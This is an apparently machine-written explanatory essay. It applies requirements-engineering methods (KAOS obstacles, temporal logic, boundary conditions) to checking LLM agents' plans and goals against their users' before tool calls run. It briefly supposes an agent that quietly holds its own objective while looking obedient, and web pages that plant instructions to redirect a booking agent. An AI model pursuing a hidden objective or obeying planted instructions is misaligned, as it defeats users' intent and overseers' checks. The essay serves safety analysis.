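# Formal detection of goal conflicts between an AI agent and its principal before the agent acts

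## What does it take to check an agent's goals against its user's before it acts?

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that send email, edit files or make payments. It works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, which is usually the user who typed the request. Sometimes the agent pursues something the user does not want. Detecting such a conflict formally means expressing the user's goals and the agent's goals in logic and having a program check whether they are compatible before the agent acts.

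The methods come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that studies what a system is for and what it must do. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier argued for looking for problems at the level of goals, before the system is built and while its designers are still free to change it. With an LLM agent, the software already exists, the goals arrive with each request, and the agent may start on them seconds later, which leaves much less time to find problems.

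### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is one proposed action consisting of a tool and its parameter values. The program runs each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message. Codex also has a tool for writing and updating a task plan, so the plan is text that can change as results come in.

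A model's tool call does nothing until the surrounding program executes it, so a check just before execution can still prevent harm. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) puts a guardrail there, a separate check that allows or blocks each tool call. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent proposes a call to the money-transfer tool that would pay Daniel $30. The guardrail can block the call before any money leaves the account and ask the user what they meant. Other protections may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex puts around its own command-line tool does not cover tools from outside providers, which have to enforce their own limits.

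*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies by when the check happens. Fifteen check a complete plan before the first action, so the plan can be rejected before the agent does anything irreversible, but most of these need a finite workflow defined in advance. Eight check each action shortly before it runs. This suits an agent that plans as it goes, but it cannot cover actions the agent has not generated yet. Six examine the record afterwards, which helps auditors but is too late to prevent the actions.

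Checking each call separately can miss a problem that appears only in the whole plan. For example, forty deletions on a shared drive can each look harmless but together remove every file that anyone was free to delete.

### Goals, facts and the KAOS method

A goal states how things should be, and a system's behaviour can satisfy or violate it, whereas a domain property describes how the world is regardless of what the system does. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) made this distinction basic to its approach, and a railway example in van Lamsweerde's 2003 slides of the same title shows why. The goal is that the doors are closed whenever the train is moving. The software can't detect motion directly and has only a measured speed, so the designer relies on the domain property that the train is moving exactly when the measured speed is not zero. If that property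 holds, software that keeps the doors closed at any non-zero reading achieves the goal. If the sensor sticks at zero, the doors can open on a moving train even though the software meets its specification.

KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and others have developed since the early 1990s, organises goals into a graph. Analysts ask *why* a goal matters to find the larger goal behind it, and *how* to achieve it to find its subgoals. Subgoals can be jointly sufficient for their parent goal (an AND-refinement) or alternative ways to achieve it (an OR-refinement). Analysts stop refining when they can assign each remaining subgoal to a single component, which is any active part of the system, whether human, device or program. Requirements engineers call a component an "agent", but here that word refers only to AI agents.

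Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use a self-driving car as a small example in *From Failure to Alignment*. The goal of safe pedestrian crossings splits into two subgoals, always detecting the crossing and always braking at it. A perception component handles detection and a braking component handles braking. The argument also depends on a domain property, that the crossing is visible.

A subgoal that falls to the new software becomes a requirement. One that falls to a person or device in its surroundings becomes an assumption, which the software has no power to enforce. With these pieces in place, van Lamsweerde states the check as follows:

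requirements, assumptions, domain properties ⊨ goal

The symbol ⊨ means that the goal holds in every behaviour in which everything on the left holds. The statements on the left must also be consistent, because contradictory premises entail every goal and the check would always succeed. Bennaceur and colleagues point out that learned components make the domain properties the weakest part, because a system may meet its requirements under the conditions its builders considered but violate them in fog or when the pedestrian is a small child.

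In a 2004 keynote with the same main title, van Lamsweerde counted about 20 industrial projects that had used the method at one Belgian firm. Seven of them had between 56 and 640 goals each, and a medium-sized project took three to eight person-months. Most of the projects involved no formal analysis, which was intended for critical parts. The user of an LLM agent doesn't have an analyst or several months to do this work.

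### Goals as formulas about time

Goals such as "whenever the train moves" or "never delete" concern sequences of events, and ordinary logic has no operators for those. Linear temporal logic (LTL) supplies them. It treats a behaviour as a sequence of states, one after another, and a formula is true or false at each position in the sequence. Four operators do most of the work:

- "Always P" is true at a position if P holds there and at every later position.
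- "Eventually P" is true if P holds there or at some later position.
- "Next P" is true if P holds at the position immediately after.
- "P until Q" is true if Q holds there or at some later position, and P holds at every position before that.

Much of the literature writes these as G, F, X and U. Words are safer here, since F will shortly stand for something else.

Most goals in KAOS fit a few patterns. An Achieve goal has the form "always, if C then eventually T", where C is a triggering condition and T a target. A Maintain goal has the form "always, if C then T", and an Avoid goal has the form "always, if C then not T". Temporal operators such as "eventually" can include deadlines. For example, van Lamsweerde and Letier formalise an ambulance service's rule that it must mobilise an ambulance within three minutes of each call about an incident.

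The same notation can express rules about tool calls, such as these two from Dantas and colleagues: "always, if the agent is not authenticated then it does not access data" and "always, if there is a tool call then next there is a check of its output". They found that temporal logic was the most common formal basis in their field, used in 13 of the 38 studies. Because an agent's plan is a finite list of actions, they use a version of LTL for finite sequences, in which anything that must "eventually" be true has to become true before the plan ends.

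### An agent that looks after a team drive

A user asks an agent to free space on a team drive whenever it is full, and never to delete files under legal hold, meaning files that the organisation must preserve because a court case may need them. Three letters are enough for a first model:

- F: the drive is full.
- H: only held files remain on the drive.
- D: the agent deletes a file.

The user's two goals then become:

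- always, if F then next D
- always, if H then next not D

An uneventful stretch of work might go like this.

| Step | F: drive full | H: only held files remain | D: agent deletes a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no |

Both goals hold here. The drive fills up at step 1 and the deletion follows at step 2, while H is never true, so the second goal forbids nothing. If the agent had posted a reminder to the team at step 2 instead of deleting anything, the first goal would have failed, even if a deletion came at step 3, because "next" requires the deletion at the step right after the drive fills up. "Always, if F then eventually D" would still have held with the deletion at step 3. It is unclear from the user's sentence which of the two formulas is right.

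The translation also loses some of the user's meaning elsewhere. The user asked to free space, but the formula requires deletion, so an agent that moved old files to an archive would do what the user asked and still break the formula. The legal-hold rule has become narrower. Its link to H and D relies on the domain property that any deletion removes a held file when only held files remain. While other files remain, the second formula doesn't stop the agent from deleting a held one, and a fuller model would need a separate letter for that action. The two formulas are good enough for studying how the goals interact, but a guardrail that enforced them literally would allow some forbidden deletions.

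KAOS also involves checking whether the agent can meet these goals at all. According to van Lamsweerde, a component cannot realise a goal if it cannot monitor the conditions that trigger it or control the outcome. The agent controls deletion, but to respect legal holds it must also be able to find out which files are on hold. If the drive's tools return only names and sizes, it cannot do this reliably, however well it reasons. Even with a tool that reports holds, meeting the goal depends on the legal department keeping its list of holds up to date.

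### Three comparisons under one name

"The agent's goals conflict with the user's" can refer to any of three comparisons, and they need different evidence.

One comparison is among the user's own goals and does not involve the agent. The program takes the two team-drive formulas and the domain properties and looks for a boundary condition, a formula describing circumstances in which goals that are otherwise compatible cannot all be met. If there is one, the conflict is in the request, and even an agent that had adopted the user's goals word for word would have to break one of them when those circumstances arose. Requirements engineers have worked on this comparison for decades, and their tools fit it best.

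Checking an agent's goals against its user's literally means comparing the agent's objective with the user's goals. Suppose the agent has picked up the objective of keeping the drive at least half empty from a line about storage costs in its standing instructions. For months its behaviour might look just like obedience, because there is plenty of old material to clear out. The conflict exists all that time, but a check could detect it in advance only if the agent's objective were available for comparison.

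The remaining comparison tests the agent's plan against the user's goals. Dantas and colleagues define it as deciding whether a plan, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies a formula. The standard technique is model checking, which *U-Define* (2026) describes in three steps: build a formal model of possible states and the transitions between them, state the desired properties, and explore every behaviour of the model to check whether those properties hold. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) applies model checking to plans written in ordinary language. A language model turns the plan into a state model and the desired outcome into LTL, and an existing model checker then tests one against the other.

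A bad plan does not show that an agent has a bad objective, because an agent that wants exactly what the user wants may still misread a file list and schedule a held file for deletion. An agent with the wrong objective can also produce a faultless plan. If it aims to keep the drive half empty, its plan can match the user's wishes on a day when there is enough junk to delete, so a clean result today is weak evidence about next month. She and her colleagues limit their guardrail to actions based on misunderstandings of the user's request or unjustified assumptions about it, so they do not need to determine the agent's deeper objective.

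### The inputs, and which of them exist

All three comparisons need the user's goals in a checkable form and domain properties that connect those goals to what the agent can observe and do. The two comparisons that involve the agent also need its objective or plan.

Checking an agent's goals against its user's before it acts requires knowing at least some of those goals in advance, but even professional agent builders rarely start with them. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 practitioners, whose teams repeatedly scoped a need, built the agent, watched what it did and revised the requirements. They typically learned what they wanted by seeing the agent get it wrong. These interviews describe current habits in a convenience sample and don't show that writing goals down first is impossible.

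Cannavale and colleagues observe that KAOS and related older methods assume rational components that pursue explicit goals through deliberate plans, using reasoning that an engineer wrote by hand. In an LLM agent, by contrast, prompts and tool descriptions shape the behaviour. *4D-ARE* (2026) also objects that goal-oriented methods expect consistent behaviour, whereas LLM agents are probabilistic. That objection seems too strong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier wrote a paper on obstacles, which are conditions that make a goal fail, and their examples include meeting participants who do not read their email. An LTL goal also specifies which behaviours are acceptable regardless of how a component produces them, so randomness in the model does not prevent checking a given sequence of actions.

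The more serious gap is that nobody has written down the agent's objective. Its plan is easier to obtain, because the loop outputs each action as an explicit tool call and often produces a written task list. But the model can revise that list after any result, so only the call waiting to run is fixed at any given moment.

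## What can defeat a single goal?

An analyst can start checking the user's own goals before anyone knows the agent's objective. The simplest check looks for conditions under which a single goal fails, even if everyone involved means well. Requirements engineers call such a condition an obstacle. Colin Potts introduced the idea in 1995 as an informal exercise of working through scenarios in which people and software miss a goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier defined obstacles precisely in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering* (1998), and their longer 2000 paper added a full treatment of when a list of obstacles is complete.

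The method starts from the observation that first drafts of goals are too ideal. For example, a journal wants every review back within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind, the request may get lost, or the author's file may not open. These are obstacles to the goal. Safety engineers call some obstacles hazards, and security engineers call others threats, but the term "obstacle" covers them all because it is defined only by the goal that fails.

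### The two conditions

Let G be a goal and Dom the set of domain properties. A statement O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

1. O, Dom ⊨ not G (obstruction)
2. O, Dom ⊭ false (domain-consistency)

Under the first condition, G fails in every behaviour where O and the domain properties hold. Under the second, O is consistent with the domain properties, so O is true in at least one possible behaviour.

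Van Lamsweerde and Letier use a pressure alarm to show why the second condition matters. The goal is that the alarm sounds whenever the device is running and the pressure is too low. One candidate obstacle is that the alarm stays silent at low pressure during startup, and that at some moment the device is running and starting up at the same time while the pressure is too low. Together, these two parts entail that the goal fails. But the device cannot be in startup mode and running mode at the same time, so the obstacle can never occur, and guarding against it would waste effort.

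Most goals have the form "always P", so obstacles have the form "eventually Q", and a single occurrence violates the goal. In a library where every request for a book should eventually succeed, the obstacle is that one reader never gets a requested book because somebody else always borrows the returned copy first. Finding an obstacle therefore shows that a goal can fail, but not how often it will. Applying the same construction to several goals gives divergence, where the goals cannot all be met together although each could be met alone.

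### Regression

Negating a goal always gives a candidate obstacle, but usually an uninformative one, along the lines of "somebody who should have come did not". Regression makes the candidate more specific by working backwards through the domain properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier demonstrate it on a program that schedules meetings. The goal is:

always, if a person is an intended participant in a meeting, knows about it and finds it convenient, then eventually that person takes part.

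The procedure goes as follows.

1. Negate the goal. Eventually there is a meeting and an intended participant who knows about it and finds it convenient, and from then on this person never takes part.
2. Find a necessary condition for the target. In this domain, a person takes part in a meeting only if the meeting is being held and is convenient for that person at the time. Turned round: if the meeting is not being held, or is not convenient, the person does not take part.
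3. Substitute. Replace "never takes part" with "at every moment, the meeting is not being held or is not convenient".
4. Repeat with further domain properties for as long as the results are too vague to use.

The condition from step 3 covers two situations. In one, the meeting never takes place, which the paper calls an indefinite postponement. In the other, the meeting suited the person at first but no longer does when it takes place, which is the last-minute impediment. A second round can split the impediment according to whether the date or the location has stopped fitting the person's constraints, since a meeting is convenient only if both fit.

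Choosing another necessary condition in step 2 gives a different result. A person takes part only if the date they have in mind is the actual date. Substituting the negation of this condition gives a participant who has the wrong date in mind. This person wants to come and has time, but turns up on Thursday for a meeting that took place on Wednesday.

The substitution is safe because it replaces a statement with one that guarantees it. An inconvenient meeting guarantees an absence, so the more specific condition still guarantees that the goal fails. The replaced phrase must stand under an even number of negations, since an odd number would reverse the implication. Everything regression produces therefore meets the obstruction condition automatically, but domain-consistency needs a separate check.

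Analysts can start with very few domain properties and, at step 2, ask people who know the field what must be true for the target to come about. The procedure can therefore also guide interviews. For the meeting scheduler, van Lamsweerde and Letier formally derived the 17 obstacles that Potts had found informally, and about a dozen more.

### A held file without a tag

The first model of the team drive had a gap: while other files remained, its second formula allowed the agent to delete a held one. A version that treats each file separately closes the gap:

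always, for every file, if the file is on legal hold then the agent does not delete it.

Its negation is that eventually the agent deletes a file that is on hold. Because this goal forbids an event, the useful domain property is one that gives a sufficient condition for the event. Suppose the agent can recognise a hold only by a tag on the file, and its cleaning rule is to delete every old file that has no such tag. Substituting the rule's condition for the deletion gives:

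eventually, a cleanup reaches an old file that is on hold and has no hold tag.

This meets the obstruction condition because the rule then leads to a forbidden deletion. It also meets the consistency condition, unless the domain includes the property that every file on hold has a tag. Whether that property is true depends on the legal department and the storage service.

For a file to have a tag, somebody must have added it, and no later copy or move may have removed it. Another round of analysis therefore gives two more specific obstacles. The hold may begin on Monday but the tags may not be added until Wednesday, or a colleague may copy a tagged file into another folder and the copy, which is also under hold, may have no tag.

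Both obstacles can occur even when the agent has a good objective and reasons well. Checking its plan against the tags would find nothing wrong, because the plan and the check would share the same mistake. Regression can expose the problem before the first cleanup. Comparing the tags with the legal department's own list of holds would then show whether the problem already exists on this drive.

### Patterns and checklists

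These derivations are slow to do by hand, so van Lamsweerde and Letier collected refinement patterns, which are derivations done once in general form. They checked the patterns with STeP, a theorem prover for temporal logic. An analyst only has to recognise that a goal fits a pattern and fill in the pattern's variables.

The milestone pattern applies to goals of the form "always, if C then eventually T" where T cannot come about until some milestone M has been reached. Failure then takes one of two forms:

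- eventually C holds, and M never comes about
- eventually C holds and M comes about, but from then on T never does

These two cases are mutually exclusive and together cover every failure. In the meeting scheduler, C is a request for a participant's free dates, T is the participant supplying them, and M is the request reaching the participant. Either the request never arrives, or it arrives and the participant never answers. The distinction is useful because a second email may help if the participant forgot, but not if the address is wrong.

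The paper also offers checklists that need no logic, though they come without any guarantee of correctness or completeness. One of them applies whenever a component must observe or control something in order to meet its goal. The analyst then considers whether the information might be unavailable, might arrive too late, or might be wrong. The last case, called wrong belief, has a list of causes of its own, and these carry over easily to an agent that knows the world only through its tools. On the team drive they might look like this:

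| Cause of the wrong belief | Example on the team drive |
|---|---|
| The source supplied wrong information | The legal department's list omits a file |
| Something corrupted it on the way | A tool cuts off a long file listing without a warning |
| It is out of date | The agent read the tags an hour before deleting |
| The component no longer has it | The list of holds has dropped out of the text the model works from |
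| The component inferred wrongly | The agent takes "case closed" to mean that the hold has ended |
| The component confused it with something else | Two folders have the same name |

A checklist is probably the most practical part of the method for users of an LLM agent. They could go through it in a few minutes when setting up the agent's tools, and several of the answers would suggest a fix, such as rereading the tags just before each deletion.

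### When a list of obstacles is complete

A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is domain-complete for G if

not O₁, …, not Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

In words, if none of the listed obstacles ever occurs, the domain properties guarantee the goal.

To show how much this depends on Dom, van Lamsweerde and Letier use an example that Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, published in 1995 after a real aircraft incident. The goal is that whenever an aircraft is moving on the runway, its reverse thrust is enabled, so that the pilot can use the engines to slow down. The software enables reverse thrust according to whether the wheels are turning. The goal therefore splits into an assumption about the aircraft and a requirement on the software:

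- always, if the aircraft is moving on the runway then its wheels are turning (assumption)
- always, if the wheels are turning then reverse thrust is enabled (requirement)

Three domain properties state that the wheels can turn only if they are out, nothing is blocking them, and the aircraft is not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). Regression derives an obstacle to the assumption from each property. In the aquaplaning obstacle, the aircraft lands on a wet runway and slides at speed without its wheels turning. The software then leaves reverse thrust off, as specified, when the pilot needs it.

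These three obstacles form a complete set if Dom includes a fourth property: if an aircraft is moving on the runway with its wheels out and free and without aquaplaning, then its wheels are turning. Without that property the set is incomplete, because the other three properties give only necessary conditions for turning, and it doesn't follow that a moving aircraft's wheels turn when none of the obstacles occurs.

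The fourth property amounts to a claim that there is no other way for the wheels to stand still. The logic cannot test this claim. If it is false, the completeness check still succeeds, and the analysts have a proof based on their own mistake.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also give a way to complete any list of obstacles. The analyst adds one more obstacle, the remainder, which is that the goal eventually fails although none of the listed obstacles is present. This completes the list without identifying the missing obstacles. The analyst then checks whether the domain properties rule the remainder out. If they don't, further regression may break it into causes that someone can recognise and deal with.

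For the team drive, ruling out the remainder is conceivable because a storage service has a limited number of operations that can remove a tag, and its operator can list them and restrict who may use them. It is much harder for an agent that books flights on the open internet. Its user wants any flight it buys to be the one they asked for. Known obstacles include an outdated page, a city with two airports, and instructions on a page to book something else. Completing the list would mean asserting that a page with none of these problems always leads to the right booking. Nobody can responsibly assert that about pages that strangers write and can change after the analysis. The remainder stays on the list, so failing to find a known obstacle is only weak evidence that the booking will be right.

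Two approaches partly solve this problem. One is to restrict the agent to a few sites and fixed tools, which makes a closing property more plausible but gives up much of the agent's usefulness. The other is to test the goal itself just before the agent acts, for instance by comparing the flight in the payment call with the user's request. This test needs no list of causes, but it also depends on the domain, because the details in the call may come from a misleading page.

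### The London Ambulance Service

The London Ambulance Service's new computer-aided dispatch system failed in October 1992 and again in November, and an official inquiry published its findings in 1993. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry's documentation. The top-level goal is that every reported incident gets resolved. The lowest-level goals are each for a single component, such as the dispatch software, the radio network, the printers at ambulance stations, the data terminals in the vehicles, or the crews. Van Lamsweerde and Letier then used regression, patterns and checklists to derive obstacles to each lowest-level goal.

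One goal requires a mobilised ambulance within 11 minutes' travel of an incident to arrive within 11 minutes. Using a pattern for interrupted conditions, the analysts looked for what must remain true on the way and found two conditions: the ambulance stays mobilised for that incident, and its travel time to the scene keeps falling. The first fails if the crew's mobilisation is cancelled or its destination changes. The second fails if the ambulance stops or goes the wrong way, which the analysts traced through further refinement to breakdowns, traffic, diversions and crews in unfamiliar territory. Read literally, the second condition is too strict, because an ambulance that waits at a red light violates it even if it arrives in ten minutes.

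Another goal is that once an ambulance crew intervenes, the incident is eventually resolved. Regression showed that this goal can fail if the ambulance has too little of some resource because the crew has already used it on another patient. Completing the list added the case where the resource is on board but the crew does not use it on the patient who needs it, for instance because they have the wrong information about that patient.

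The paper sets the obstacles for two parts of the goal graph, getting an allocated ambulance moving and knowing that it has moved, against what happened in 1992. The obstacles with a recorded counterpart were these:

| Goal | Component | Obstacle | What happened in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the order to the station | Dispatch software | The order does not go out | No telephone line was free |
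| Carry the order to the station | Communications network | The order does not arrive | Radio congestion and blackspots |
| Mobilise the allocated ambulance, and no other | Crew | Another ambulance takes the order | Crews took different vehicles from those the software had allocated |
| Acknowledge the mobilisation | Crew | The crew forgets, or presses the wrong button | Crews did not press the status buttons, or pressed them in the wrong order |
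| Deliver the acknowledgement | Communications network | The acknowledgement does not arrive | Communication bottlenecks and radio blackspots |
| Record the acknowledgement | Dispatch software | The software ignores it | The system failed to catch all data |

Van Lamsweerde and Letier conclude that their obstacles cover the problems that occurred and many that could have occurred but did not, such as a printer producing an unreadable order. The two published lists have about 35 entries, roughly a quarter of which match something recorded in 1992.

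This demonstrates well that the method can find the right kind of problem, but it does not test whether the method can predict failures. The analysts already knew how the system had failed, and they took some of their goals and domain knowledge from the report on those failures. One cause listed for crews taking another vehicle is "established work practice", which an analyst in 1991 would have had to learn about from the crews. The lists also treat obstacles one at a time, whereas van Lamsweerde and Letier note that in 1992 several obstacles made each other's effects worse.

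### Learning obstacles from counterexamples

All of these derivations were manual. In 2012 Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, automated most of the work by combining a model checker with a program that learns logical rules from examples. Their procedure repeats a cycle:

1. Build a model of every behaviour that the known domain properties allow.
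2. Have the model checker find a behaviour that violates the goal (a counterexample) and one that achieves it (a witness).
3. Give both to the learning program, which proposes conditions that are present in the counterexample and absent from the witness. These are candidate obstacles.
4. Let an engineer choose the likely and serious ones, and add any domain properties that the candidates bring to mind.
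5. Add the negation of each chosen obstacle to the model, and start again. Stop when the model checker finds no more counterexamples.

Their small example is a railway signal. The goal is that whenever the signal shows stop, the train is stopped at the next step. Under two domain properties, a train stops only if the driver responds and only if the signal is visible. In the first counterexample the signal changes to stop and the driver ignores it, while in the witness the signal changes and the train stops. From these the program learns the obstacle of an unresponsive driver. With that case excluded, the model checker finds a counterexample in which something hides the signal, and the program learns the obstacle of an invisible signal. A third round finds no counterexample, so the two obstacles are domain-complete.

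A train with a responsive driver and a visible signal can still fail to stop if its brakes fail. The example has no variable for brakes, so no counterexample could include them. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that their cycle leads to a complete set, but only relative to the domain properties they start with or add. Automation ensures that no consequence of what the engineer wrote down is overlooked, and an engineer who reads the counterexamples may notice that a property is missing. In the ambulance study, for instance, one counterexample showed an incident being resolved before any ambulance had reached it.

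For the ambulance goals, the tool produced all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had described, and some new ones. In one new obstacle, an ambulance loses its allocation to the incident after setting off, which Alrajeh and colleagues connect with incorrect allocations in the inquiry report. The tool also proposed some conditions that were too general, such as a driver being unresponsive when the signal was not at stop. Supplying more witnesses reduced this problem. The translation of a formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length, so the method handles one goal at a time with a small number of relevant properties. It has no built-in way to decide which properties of a large domain are relevant.

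### Obstacles with probabilities

The tag example relied on a rule that the agent deletes every old file without a tag. A language model is not guaranteed to follow that rule. It might leave a file alone because the name contains the words "witness statement", so a missing tag does not entail a forbidden deletion. The strict definition would therefore not count the missing tag as an obstacle, which is plainly wrong.

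Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, relax the definition in a way that handles this. An obstacle needs only a non-zero chance of occurring and a non-zero chance of defeating the goal when it does:

P(O | Dom) > 0 and P(not G | O, Dom) > 0

Goals can also have a required level of satisfaction. British ambulance standards, for example, required an ambulance at the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. The analyst estimates the probabilities of the most specific obstacles and combines them upwards. If a parent obstacle needs all of its causes together, their probabilities multiply, along with the chance that the combination really produces the parent. If any one cause is enough, the formula for independent causes is

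P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O₁) · P(O | O₁)) · (1 − P(O₂) · P(O | O₂)) · …

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde illustrate this with assumed figures. An ambulance is in an unfamiliar area in 20% of cases, its navigation device is out of order in 10%, and when both are true it gets lost 95% of the time. That gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Traffic jams hold up 2% of ambulances and 0.5% break down. Of the lost ambulances 99% arrive late, as do 98% of those in traffic and all of those that break down. The chance of a late arrival is then

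1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99) · (1 − 0.02 × 0.98) · (1 − 0.005 × 1) ≈ 4.29%

A mobilised ambulance arrives in time in about 95.7% of cases, which looks good enough on its own. But dispatchers must first allocate an ambulance, which succeeds in 98% of cases, and then mobilise it, which succeeds in 98.9%. (The paper prints 98.4% for mobilisation, but its inputs and final result both require 98.9%.) Multiplying the three rates gives 92.8%, which misses the standard. When the other obstacles are removed from the calculation, no single one of the three obstacles takes the result below 95%, but any two together do. The worst pair is getting lost and getting stuck in traffic, at 93.2%.

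The same arithmetic gives a worse result for a legal hold, where the required level is presumably 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of held files lack a tag and that the agent deletes 90% of the old untagged files it reaches. Each old held file then has a 1.8% chance of deletion. In a cleanup that reaches 100 of them, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%. This assumes that tags go missing independently. In practice, they may go missing for a whole court case at once, which would make a loss less likely in any one cleanup but much larger when it happened.

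An ambulance service can take such figures from its records, but somebody who has just set up an agent has no records, and a new model or a reworded prompt can make old ones useless. A later paper by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, treats the frequency of an obstacle as itself uncertain. An agent on the open internet has the further problem that somebody may want the obstacle to occur. Misleading instructions might appear on only one ordinary web page in a million, but the owner of a page can show them to every agent that visits.

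## When do goals that can all be met still clash?

An obstacle can defeat a single goal, but some failures arise only when two or more goals conflict. Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov (2003), in *Requirements Interaction Management*, describe a library whose users want to keep a book for as long as they need it, while the staff want it back after a fixed number of days. Both goals can be met as long as everyone finishes in time. If somebody still needs a book at the deadline, no loan system can satisfy both. The example comes from *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998), which named this situation "divergence" and described it as a frequent, weaker form of conflict.

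### Nine kinds of inconsistency

The 1998 paper placed divergence in a wider classification. The table is based on the summary by Robinson and colleagues. Most of its examples come from the meeting scheduler, but the example of an outright conflict comes from the team drive.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process-level deviation | The analysts break a rule of their own method | They make two components responsible for a goal that should have one |
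| Instance-level deviation | The running system breaks a requirement | One participant ignores the request for free dates |
| Terminology clash | One concept has two names | "Attends" and "participates" |
| Designation clash | One name covers two concepts | "Attending" means staying to the end, or coming for part of the meeting |
| Structure clash | One concept has two structures | Excluded dates are single points in one place and intervals in another |
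| Conflict | The statements contradict each other whatever happens | "Delete a file every day" and "never delete a file" |
| Divergence | The statements contradict each other in some circumstances | The library loan |
| Competition | Two instances of the same goal diverge | Two meetings need the only convenient date |
| Obstruction | Some circumstance defeats a single goal | A last-minute impediment keeps a participant away |

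Clashes over names can hide a contradiction from a program. Suppose one of the user's rules is about "deleting" files and another is about "removing" them. If the translation into logic gives each verb its own letter, the program treats them as unrelated actions and misses any contradiction between the two rules.

Later authors use the word "conflict" more loosely. Matulevičius and Heymans (2005), in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, call goals conflicting if they become inconsistent under some boundary condition, which is divergence in the 1998 classification. The distinction is worth keeping because an ordinary consistency check finds outright conflicts but misses divergences.

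### The mine pump

The standard example of divergence is a controller for a pump in a mine. If the water stays high, the mine may flood, and if the pump runs while there is methane, the mine may explode. Three letters are enough:

- W: the water is high.
- M: there is methane.
- P: the pump is on.

Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, formalise the two goals as follows:

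- always, if M then next not P
- always, if W then next P

Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, add a domain property about the effect of pumping: if the pump is on at two steps in a row, the water is not high at the step after them. The boundary condition is

eventually (W and M)

or in words, at some moment the water is high and there is methane.

In general, let G₁, …, Gₙ be the goals and Dom the domain properties. A formula B is a boundary condition if it meets three conditions:

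- **Logical inconsistency:** B, G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ false
- **Minimality:** for each goal Gᵢ, if we leave Gᵢ out, B, the remaining goals and Dom ⊭ false
- **Non-triviality:** B is not equivalent to not (G₁ and … and Gₙ)

The goals diverge if there is at least one such formula.

*Logical inconsistency* means that the goals cannot all hold in any behaviour where B is true. In the mine, if W and M are both true at step 5, the methane goal requires the pump to be off at step 6 and the high-water goal requires it to be on. This condition excludes circumstances in which all the goals can still be met. "Eventually W" fails it because, when the water is high and there is no methane, the controller can meet both goals by starting the pump.

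*Minimality* means that dropping any one goal removes the contradiction. Without the methane goal, high water and methane at step 0 can be followed by the pump running at step 1 and nothing further. Without the high-water goal, the pump can stay off at step 1. Both behaviours respect the domain property, since the pump never runs for two steps in a row.

Minimality excludes formulas that the domain properties make impossible, because these would contradict any set of goals. It also excludes formulas that contradict one goal on its own. "Eventually, M and next P" is the negation of the methane goal, so dropping the high-water goal leaves the contradiction in place. Minimality also keeps goals that play no part in the conflict out of the set. If a third goal required the controller to log every methane reading, dropping it would not remove the contradiction, so "eventually (W and M)" would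 not be a boundary condition for all three goals together.

*Non-triviality* excludes the formula "the goals do not all hold". In the mine, that formula meets both other conditions, but an engineer learns nothing from it. The formula "eventually (W and M)" is different because the goals can fail without it being true. If there is methane at step 0, the pump is on at step 1, and the water is never high, the methane goal fails even though high water and methane never occur together.

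Non-triviality seems to be a later addition. According to Robinson and colleagues, the 1998 definition instead required B to be true in some feasible scenario. Minimality already ensures that B is consistent with the domain properties.

### A condition that fails, and one that should

Degiovanni and colleagues also print a formula that their tool produced for the mine pump:

eventually ((not W and M and P) or (W and (M or not P)))

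They present it as more general than "eventually (W and M)", meaning that the simpler formula implies it, and they call it a potential boundary condition that still needs checking. It fails the logical inconsistency condition because it can be true while both goals hold. Suppose there is methane at step 0 while the pump is running, the controller switches the pump off at step 1, and neither methane nor high water occurs after that. The formula is true because of step 0, but both goals hold, since the methane goal only requires the pump to be off at the *next* step.

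The mismatch comes from the "next" operators. In the diagram from which the paper derives the formula, the pump responds at the same moment as the methane or the high water occurs. If we remove "next" from both goals, the formula contradicts them, but only trivially, because it is then equivalent to their negation, that is, at some moment the pump is on with methane present or off with the water high. The tool would not detect this because it tests for triviality by comparing the text of the formulas.

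Generality should be used with some caution as a measure of a boundary condition's quality. Given the domain properties, every boundary condition implies that at least one goal fails, so the most general candidate is always the trivial one.

Other formulas pass all three conditions and still describe no clash. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) lists this one for the mine pump:

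(W and next not P) or eventually (M and next P)

Each half of the formula breaks one goal, so the two goals cannot both hold when the formula is true. Dropping either goal makes the half that breaks it possible. The formula is also not equivalent to the negated goals, because its first half concerns only the first step. A controller that ignores high water at step 5 breaks a goal without making the formula true. Yet the formula describes only a controller that leaves the pump off after high water or runs it after methane, which is bad control and could happen with either goal alone.

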